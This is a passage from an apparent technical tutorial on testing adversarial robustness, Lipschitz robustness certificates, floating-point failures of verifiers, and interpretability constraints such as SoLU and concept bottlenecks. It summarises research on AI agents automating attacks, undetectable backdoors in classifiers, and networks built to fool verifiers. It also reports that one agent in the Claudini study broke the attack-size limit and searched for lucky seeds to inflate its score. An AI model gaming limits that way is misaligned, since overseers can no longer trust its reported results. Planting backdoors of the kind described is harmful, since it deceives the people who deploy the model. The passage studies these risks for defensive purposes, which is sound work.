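The drop from 48% to 39% shows that 20 steps were too few. 1,000 may also be too few, so the inventors should try 2,000 and see whether accuracy keeps falling. Restarts bring accuracy down to 33%, so a single run often stops at a poor local solution. These are ordinary optimization problems and could occur on a partly robust network. If the inventors stopped here, they could report that robust accuracy was at most 33%.

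The gradient-free result is more serious because the search broke many images that PGD could not, even though it had less information. PGD's gradients must therefore be misleading or uninformative. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so robust accuracy is now at most 14%. It could be as low as 0%, because PGD may have broken some or all of the images that the search missed.

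The last result is impossible for a working attack. The grey image alone would reduce accuracy to 10% or less, so PGD failed on at least 12% of the test images when the grey image would have succeeded. This is evidence, independent of the gradient-free search, that the attack is faulty. It doesn't lower the 14% ceiling, because it concerns a different limit.

The inventors should therefore report "at most 14%" and start designing an attack for their constraint. They could try PGD on the same weights with the constraint switched off, or average the gradient over a neighborhood.

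### Can AI do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. They were writing about fixed attack programs, whereas an AI agent that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it is closer to a human researcher.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores describe what agents could do in 2025.

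In an earlier version, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), an agent gets a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can alter them. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its accuracy on the originals. Most failures came early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. When the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, Claude never found the right fix. In one case it wrote a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. Old code was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

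Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps just over half of its ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken by this standard. A low score can therefore result from real robustness or from weak agents.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved general algorithms for attacking language models over many rounds, and their best versions outperformed more than 30 published methods. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing ideas. *Claudini* argues that every new defense should at least withstand this kind of automated search. It also reports that one agent, after running out of real improvements, began exceeding the limit on the size of its attack and searching for lucky random seeds, which raised its score in development but not on held-out cases. An automated test of an activation constraint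 therefore needs separate code to enforce the threat model, or an agent may claim to have broken a defense by exceeding the limit.

Adaptive testing is just as necessary for newer systems. *AutoDojo* (2026) evaluated ten defenses against malicious instructions hidden in the material AI agents read. It found that testing with a fixed set of attacks often overestimates how well such defenses work.

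The 2020 conclusion still holds for fixed sets of attacks, including AutoAttack. It no longer holds if it means that machines can't adapt an attack to a defense, because agents have done so for more than a third of the real implementations in one benchmark. A successful attack can be checked by running the model on the altered images, but an agent's failure to find one is harder to interpret, because the agent may only have struggled with the code.

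### Why passing every test is not a guarantee

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it claims that no attack exists, and a failed attack shows only that that particular attack doesn't work. Some reasons to stop testing are still better than others. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after reducing accuracy to 11% and 37% on the defense with one detector per class, and they explained why they didn't expect to get much lower. The defense and their attacks were both simple, the defense showed no sign of masking, and doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They still described their evaluation as empirical, since nobody had proved anything about the defense.

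In theory, a network can pass every practical test and have no robustness at all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. Instead of the honest classifier h, the company delivers another one, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any input x and quickly compute a slightly changed input x′ for which

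h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the two possible answers are 1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h without the key.

Now suppose that honest training always produces a perfectly robust classifier, and that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. Let T be any efficient test of robustness. Then

Pr[T passes h] − Pr[T passes h̃]

must be negligibly small, because otherwise T itself would be a way to tell the two apart. A test that passes the robust classifier 99% of the time also passes the backdoored one about 99% of the time, even though every input to the backdoored one has an adversarial example.

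The same reasoning limits proofs of robustness. A correct proof method can never certify h̃, so an efficient one must almost always fail on h as well, even though h is robust. Certificates remain possible for networks whose structure makes them easy to prove robust, and so nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this kind in such a network.

The result's scope depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only send queries, Goldwasser and colleagues can use digital signatures, the cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message, to backdoor any classifier. It is then computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. If the tester has the weights and the training data, their constructions cover two simple training methods, one based on random Fourier features and one on ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Both constructions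 rely on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. The company can use the agreed algorithm and data, because it tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other popular training methods can be backdoored this way.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that whether a backdoor can be hidden depends on how the attacker influences training. An attacker might be able to influence it only through the labels of some training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognize the attacker's secret trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. Hidden backdoors of this type are therefore impossible, although the defender still has to obtain the examples. Goldwasser and colleagues get around this limit by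 hiding the secret in the random numbers.

People who invent activation constraints are rarely dishonest, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. But the theorem means that passing tests cannot, in general, establish robustness. A guarantee requires either a proof about the network or control over how it was trained.

### Testing claims about interpretability

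The same method works for a constraint meant to make a network understandable. The tester writes down the claim that the constraint produces the intended property, then searches for a network or an input that obeys the constraint but lacks the property. The claim has to be precise enough for a counterexample to disprove it. "Sparse activations are interpretable" is too vague to test, but it can be restated as "if only k units in a layer are active, each active unit stands for a single concept".

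A small invented network disproves that version. It sorts pictures into cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and one of its layers has two units, of which only the one with the larger value stays active. The first unit is active for cats, with a value of 1, and for cars, with a value of 2. The second is active for dogs, with a value of 1, and for trucks, with a value of 2. Later layers can identify all four classes by which unit is active and how large its value is, so the network can be perfectly accurate. It satisfies the constraint on every picture, yet each unit stands for two unrelated things.

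A defender of the constraint could reply that training would not produce such a network. This claim is weaker than a guarantee because it concerns what usually happens, and testing it requires a different search. The tester could train networks under the same constraint, with an extra loss term that rewards units for responding to several concepts. If these networks develop mixed units and are just as accurate as networks trained without the term, neither the constraint nor the need for accuracy prevents mixed units. The defender would then have to show, using networks trained without the extra term, that ordinary training avoids mixed units for some other reason.

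The tester can also search for inputs. Suppose someone has labeled a unit "cat" because cat pictures activate it most strongly. The tester takes pictures of cars and looks for small changes that activate the unit. Gradient masking can spoil this search just as it spoils an attack on k-WTA. A unit that loses the competition outputs zero, and a small change to its input usually leaves it at zero, so its gradient is zero too. The attack should therefore work with the values before the rule applies, and maximize

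yⱼ − c,

where yⱼ is the value of the "cat" unit and c is the kth largest value among the other units. Ignoring ties, this is above zero exactly when the unit becomes active, so the loss is consistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. If the search fails, the tester should run the same checks as for robustness, starting with more steps and a gradient-free search.

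## Activation constraints that come with a proof

Some activation constraints make it possible to prove that a network is robust, which tests can't do. These constraints limit how much a layer's output can change when its input changes. If every layer obeys such a limit, a short calculation on the network's logits for an image gives a robustness certificate for that image.

### The Lipschitz constant and the certificate

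The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L (it is "L-Lipschitz") if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Distance here means Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. The score of the two-coordinate classifier, 2x₁ − x₂, has a Lipschitz constant of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. At (0.5, 0.8) the score is 0.2, so no change shorter than 0.2/2.24, or about 0.089, can bring it down to zero.

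With several classes the attacker can lower one logit and raise another, which takes one more step to handle. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give the proof. Suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the input. The whole list of logits then moves by at most L‖δ‖. If the top logit falls by a and a rival's logit rises by b, both moves are part of that total, so

a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖)².

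The gap between the two logits shrinks by a + b. For a fixed value of a² + b², this sum is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2 times the total movement. The top class therefore can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < (top logit − runner-up) / (√2 · L).

If L = 1 and the two highest logits are 3.0 and 1.6, the certified radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. The smallest change that ties them moves both logits to 2.3, a distance of √(0.7² + 0.7²), which is also about 0.99. Every other class has a lower logit, so an attacker would need a larger change to make it overtake the top class. The calculation takes only one run of the network.

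The same argument works for other distances. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, states the general theorem. Under an L-infinity limit, with L also measured in that distance, the divisor is 2L instead of √2 · L, because both logits can then move by the full amount.

A large gap between logits guarantees nothing without a known Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues plot the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the gap is 10.2 at the image but reaches zero at a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a much smaller gap at that image but a certified radius of about 0.24.

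### Limiting every layer

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is impractical, but an upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, the two together stretch them by at most a factor of 6. A weight matrix's constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. Adding an offset doesn't change distances, and ReLU's constant is 1.

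By this reasoning, almost every ordinary network without attention layers already has a certificate, but a very small one. Twenty layers that each double distances give a bound of about a million on how much the whole network can stretch them. Tsuzuku and colleagues found a median certified radius of 0.012 for a small image classifier, while the median successful attack needed a change of 0.97, about 80 times as large. Most of the gap came from multiplying the layers' constants, which gave a bound roughly 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

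They then trained the network to increase its certified radii. Before computing the loss, they added √2 · cL to every logit except the correct one, where c is the target radius. The loss is small only if the correct class leads by more than this amount. After training, the median certified radius was 1.02, larger than the change that typically fooled the ordinary network. The attacks they could still find were a median of 1.7 times as large as the certified radius, so the bound was also much tighter.

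Most later designs fix L at 1 from the start. One way is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value, but this also shrinks every other direction. If a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and leaves another unchanged, dividing by 4 reduces the second to a quarter, and ten such layers would reduce it to about a millionth. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. An early method penalized departures from orthogonality, which brings the weights close to orthogonal but doesn't enforce a strict limit. Newer methods compute an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, or change the training step so that the matrix stays orthogonal.

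### Sorting instead of discarding

ReLU limits networks whose weights can't increase the distance between inputs, because it turns negative values into zero and later layers can't restore the lost distance. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that a plain ReLU network with such weights can't compute the absolute value |x|. They proposed GroupSort, which splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger value of each pair followed by the smaller.

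The absolute value function shows why MaxMin helps. Let the first layer map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which is scaled as large as a 1-Lipschitz layer allows. MaxMin sorts the pair into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the next layer can subtract the second from the first and divide by √2 to recover |x| exactly. With ReLU, one value in the pair is always zero, so adding the two values and dividing by √2 gives only |x|/2.

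Sorting never moves two lists further apart, because it lines up large values with large and small with small. GroupSort, which sorts activations within groups, is therefore 1-Lipschitz. If every weight matrix is also 1-Lipschitz, the whole network is too, and the gap between its top two logits gives a robustness certificate. GroupSort alone would not be enough, because weights that double distances at each of twenty layers would still leave a Lipschitz bound of about a million.

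k-WTA also ranks activations, but it keeps some and zeroes the rest. The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are 0.0141 apart, and the two rules treat them very differently:

| Rule | Output for (1.00, 0.99) | Output for (0.99, 1.00) | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA with k = 1 | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 1.41 |
| GroupSort | (1.00, 0.99) | (1.00, 0.99) | 0 |

k-WTA stretches the distance a hundredfold. For (1.000, 0.999) and (0.999, 1.000) the factor is a thousand, and it grows without limit as the gap closes, so k-WTA has no Lipschitz constant at all. GroupSort loses track of which unit held the larger value, but it keeps both values, and when two values cross its output doesn't jump.

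Sorting works well when a network can stretch distances only by a limited amount, but other activation functions can work too. Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if the weights obey a limit based on L-infinity distance. They left the Euclidean case open. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks can do the same if each layer adds its result to its input.

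### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without any constraint on activations. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have vote shares p₁ and p₂, the vote's winner can't change within a Euclidean radius of

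R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64.

This works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote shares can't change abruptly, however erratic the classifier is. Brau and colleagues show that each class's vote share, after conversion by Φ⁻¹, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ with respect to the image. Even a k-WTA network would get a valid certificate this way, but the proof wouldn't rely on k-WTA, and the certificate would cover the vote rather than the network itself.

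Nobody can compute the exact vote shares, so the certificate relies on a sample and holds only with a stated probability. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which proposes a Lipschitz method, puts the usual failure rate at around 0.1% and the number of noisy copies at up to 100,000 per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an approximate calculation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. But a Lipschitz network needs only one run and has no sampling error.

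### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. The best recent figures for Lipschitz networks come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which compares its network with BRONet, the strongest Lipschitz network of 2025. All radii are Euclidean distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

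| Data set | Limit | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Unaltered images | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It classified 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% certified by the best earlier Lipschitz network they list. The improvement required two billion parameters, and more than three quarters of the photographs still have no useful certificate at that radius.

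The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack in Bunzel's list is 75.28%, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. This is lower than LipNeXt's 81.7%, but it was measured against a far stronger attacker. A Euclidean limit of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value by 36, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values by 1 each. The L-infinity limit lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 8, about twelve times as far in Euclidean distance. Even the 108/255 certificates cover changes to all the values at once only if each changes by less than 2. The 75.28% is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound.

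The CIFAR-10 records for accuracy under attack and for certified accuracy both depend on generated training images. Brau and colleagues describe a network that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million of them. Without generated images, LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 falls from 81.7% to 73.2%, partly because the largest network overfits the original data.

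The choice of activation function matters much less. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Replacing this with MaxMin lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 only from 73.2% to 72.7%.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, and their central component, attention, has no Lipschitz constant. An attention layer computes how much each word should draw on the others by multiplying their internal representations together, so its scores grow roughly like the square of its input. No single L covers every input to a square, because the same step in x changes x² more as x grows. Moving x from 1 to 1.1 changes x² by 0.21, but moving it from 100 to 100.1 changes x² by about 20.

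Researchers can restore a bound by replacing the multiplication with another formula, or by keeping the inputs within a fixed range. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how much this reduces accuracy. A transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a larger one with 145 million parameters reached 21% with a bound below 10, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. When the researchers loosened the limit enough to match the baseline, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that large, the certified radius would be smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁰ even if the top logit led by 1,000.

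The upper bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything useful, though the true Lipschitz constant may be far lower. The bounded models did train without some of the usual stabilizing measures, and Brau and colleagues consider such bounding methods better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

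For images, designers can keep much of the transformer's layout and remove attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) and LipNeXt both replace it with shifts, which move some channels of the image one position to the side, up or down. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it doesn't stretch the distance between inputs. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts from a CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

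### Limits of the guarantee

A certificate doesn't cover changes outside its radius, and even a slight rotation of a photograph can exceed a Euclidean radius of 0.14. A certificate also guarantees only that the network's label is stable within that radius, not that it is correct. A network that labels everything "cat" has an unlimited certified radius on every image, and if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the proof guarantees that it will give nearby images the same wrong label.

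Certified accuracy deals with the last problem by counting only correct answers, though it needs labeled test images. Choosing another distance can help with the first. Euclidean guarantees can also be converted into guarantees for other distances, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this conversion with the best L-infinity results for randomized smoothing. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method for text that certifies an answer against a stated number of edits.

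A loose bound on L can also make the radius too small, which leaves robust images uncertified but never certifies a vulnerable one. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that training for the certificate removes much of this looseness. A slower method can check any images that are still uncertified one at a time.

Rounding is a more awkward objection because it can make a certificate false. The proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a complete verifier, a program meant either to prove that no allowed change alters a network's answer or to find one that does. They darkened each image until the verifier could barely prove it robust. They then applied the allowed change that came closest to altering the answer and adjusted the resulting pixels by up to 0.0000002,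 hoping that rounding errors would alter it. The answer changed in 82 of 320 cases, across five ways of running the same networks on ordinary hardware.

Those images were borderline by design, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images. On a small digit classifier with ordinary training, a verifier wrongly approved 1,531 of the 9,671 adversarial examples they gave it. They also attacked randomly generated linear classifiers, for which the certificate formula is exact. With many inputs, they found an adversarial example inside the certified radius about half the time. The rate fell to about 5% when they ruled out rounding error in measuring the change to the input, so measurement error accounted for much of the higher rate.

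Most of these violations are tiny. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the error was in the thirteenth decimal place, and an attacker gains little from a change that is shorter than the certified radius by so small an amount. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius still doesn't give a proof, because the size of the error depends on the model. They built a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000.

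Someone who supplies a network can deliberately make it behave differently once deployed than verification indicated. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that do this by detecting the order and precision of the computer's operations. These networks misled every verifier they tested.

The remedy is to account for rounding in the proof. Jin and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value, and certified only the lower end of the resulting range for the radius. Their attack's success rate against the random linear classifiers fell to zero. This fix covers rounding in the calculation of the certificate, but not in the network's own computation.

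Strictly speaking, a network running on a computer has no Lipschitz constant, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out. Rounding turns its output into a series of tiny steps, like those of the rounded two-coordinate classifier. Unlike k-WTA's jumps, these steps can be small enough to absorb. If rounding never moves the list of logits by more than E, the certified radius becomes

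(top logit − runner-up) / (√2 · L) − 2E/L.

With L = 1 and E = 0.001, the radius in the earlier example falls from 0.990 to 0.988. The hard part is proving that E holds for every input within the radius on the hardware that will run the network. The 2026 paper extends a measured rounding error to the whole region, but its theory doesn't cover systems that don't follow the standard rules for computer arithmetic.

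Certificates can also fail because of coding mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable faults in earlier certification programs (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025). In one demonstration, which Brau and colleagues recount, a program certified 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although most had adversarial examples within that distance. One common fault comes from power iteration, a method that estimates a matrix's largest singular value from below. Stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in a programming language that lets a computer check the code against its specification.

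The LipNeXt figures need some of the same caution, because Hu and colleagues train it in low precision and correct small departures from orthogonality only once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues note that the bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Still, LipNeXt has a proof, unlike k-WTA, and better arithmetic can fix this kind of error because we know where it enters the proof.

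No comparable theorem exists for meanings or intentions. The derivation needs a distance that reflects which changes should not affect the answer, and a number whose sign shows whether the answer has changed. Edit distance is exact but tracks meaning badly, since one added "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. Nobody has a number whose sign shows whether a property such as honesty has changed, either.

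Developers could partly address this by certifying something narrower. They could train a classifier to flag harmful requests and prove that any two edits to a given request would leave its classification unchanged. An attacker then couldn't get a flagged request through by adding a couple of typing errors, but could still rephrase it. The proof also couldn't establish that the original classification was correct.

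## Activation constraints meant to make a network interpretable

Some activation constraints are meant to let people tell what a network has detected in an input by looking at its activations. No theorem guarantees that people can understand a network that satisfies such a constraint, and training alone can defeat the constraint's purpose by putting information where people can't read it or don't think to look.

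### More features than units

Most of these constraints aim for a network in which each unit represents one feature, meaning anything the network detects in its input, such as a dog's ear or a word of German. Ordinary networks often seem to lack this property. For example, one unit in an early image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic and have usually explained them by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so that one unit takes part in several features.

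Two units can store three features if each feature is a direction instead of a single unit:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's numbers, adds the results and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half strength. If features rarely occur together, these errors do little harm, and the network can represent three features with two units. Anyone who studies the first unit alone will find that it responds to all three features.

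Large layers can use superposition on a much bigger scale, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If superposition lowers the loss, a constraint that forbids it should make the network worse, and training will favor any way around the constraint.

### SoLU

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition while a language model trains, instead of untangling the features afterwards, as sparse autoencoders do. They replaced the activation function in the model's MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately and contain the units usually called neurons. The new function, SoLU, is

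SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Softmax gives each unit a share of a total of 1, and larger values get disproportionately large shares. SoLU multiplies each value by its share.

Suppose a feature activates only one of four units, giving (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns this into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is instead spread evenly over all four units as (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first vector keeps about 95% of its length and the second only 25%, so a feature can affect later layers more strongly when it is on a single unit. SoLU resembles a soft k-WTA in that large values suppress small ones, but it is smooth and never forces a unit to exactly zero.

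By itself, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, a standard operation that takes a list of numbers, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The SoLU models then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

"Softmax Linear Units" tested the interpretability of 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without. Evaluators from the paper's own team looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. After a minute or two, they marked the neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU and about 35% without. In the largest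 model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 42% and 33%. That difference is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the 16-layer models with and without SoLU, so some of the gain may not come from SoLU.

### What the LayerNorm undoes

Elhage and colleagues added the LayerNorm to improve training, but came to believe that it helped partly by letting superposition back in. Take a feature spread over two of four units:

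| Step | Activations |
|---|---|
| Before SoLU | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

LayerNorm would also have turned the original (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), so it has undone the shrinkage. Researchers who inspect the activations between the shrinkage and LayerNorm see a much weaker signal than the next layer receives.

LayerNorm ignores the overall size of a list, so the denominator in softmax, which all the units share, cancels out:

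LayerNorm(x · softmax(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x)).

Units in SoLU compete only through the denominator, and that competition changes the numbers researchers look at without affecting the rest of the network. The exponential does affect the rest of the network, because it makes large values dominate small ones. If a strong feature on the third unit is added to the weak feature spread across the first two, the input becomes (1, 1, 4, 0) and LayerNorm returns about (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60). The first two units now differ from the fourth by only 0.03, so the weak feature has almost disappeared.

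This fits Elhage and colleagues' proposal that a SoLU model has two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate when present, while features spread over many neurons matter mainly when no aligned feature is active. As a check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially before names of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text when measured after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, though the effect was large.

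"Softmax Linear Units" warned that someone who studied only the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood every feature. The researchers later also lost confidence in their measure, which judged neurons by their strongest activations. Their further experiments suggested that once someone optimizes for making those activations readable, they are a poor guide to how a neuron behaves when it is less active.

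SoLU still made real progress possible. Elhage and colleagues had learned almost nothing about the early MLP layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found, for example, three neurons that respond to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model they could also check a neuron's label against its weights, which gives much better evidence than a label someone chose after two minutes of reading. One neuron responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and its weights raised the probability of base64 strings.

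### Concept bottlenecks

Unlike SoLU, which leaves the network free to choose its own features, a concept bottleneck model has to use features that people have chosen. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the model as two functions, ŷ = f(g(x)). The first, g, turns an input such as a knee x-ray into scores for named concepts such as "bone spurs". The second, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and a doctor who sees a wrong concept score can correct it and get a new prediction.

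The architecture does guarantee that the prediction depends on the input only through the concept scores. Whether the scores mean what their names suggest depends on training. Developers can train the two stages in three ways:

- **Independently.** The first stage learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequentially.** The first stage learns the concepts, and the second then learns from the first stage's scores.
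- **Jointly.** Both stages learn together by minimizing λ · (concept loss) + (answer loss), where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

A score can identify its concept perfectly and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Imagine a model with one concept, bone spurs, where any score above 0.5 means "present". Suppose severity depends entirely on something else, such as lost cartilage, and that the model gives these scores:

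| | Mild arthritis | Severe arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| No bone spurs | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bone spurs | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The model identifies bone spurs correctly every time, but its second stage can also infer severity from the score, since only severe cases get 0.4 or 0.9. The model uses cartilage to diagnose arthritis and encodes the result in the score's decimals, although it seems to use bone spurs.

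Leakage also spoils corrections. Suppose the model gives a severe case a bone-spur score of 0.9, and a doctor who sees no bone spurs on the x-ray changes the score to 0. The closest score the second stage was trained on is 0.1, which stands for a mild case, so the prediction may change from severe to mild. The doctor was right about the bone spurs, but changing the score also removed the information it carried about cartilage.

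### Experiments on leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on about 36,000 knee x-rays with ten concepts. They trained models that had only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. A single concept gives little information about severity, so a model that relied only on it should do about as badly as that predictor. The figures are root mean square errors in the severity grade, so lower is better.

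| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model using one concept did almost as well as a model using ten, and it hardly mattered which concept it used. The tenth concept was one of the two least informative. Predictions from its true value had an error of 0.80, but the joint model that used only that concept had an error of 0.44, the lowest of the ten single-concept models. Its score for the concept must therefore have contained a lot of other information.

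Margeloiu and colleagues also found little sign of leakage in the sequential models, and suggested that a first stage trained without the answer has no incentive to store information about it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can happen without that incentive. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a first stage to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so the true labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second stage trained on the scores still classified digits as odd or even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

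The scores are informative because they vary with how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score for 4 than one that doesn't, so the second stage can use the two scores as rough coordinates of the image.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model using only the true values of two concepts can reach at most 0.875, because the third decides the answer whenever the first two disagree. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its scores for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third.

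One obvious repair, adding a spare unit for the missing concept, didn't help because the unit often failed to capture that concept and the labeled units stayed mixed. Another, removing the correlations between concept units, also failed because uncorrelated quantities can still carry a lot of information about each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have no correlation even though x determines x² completely.

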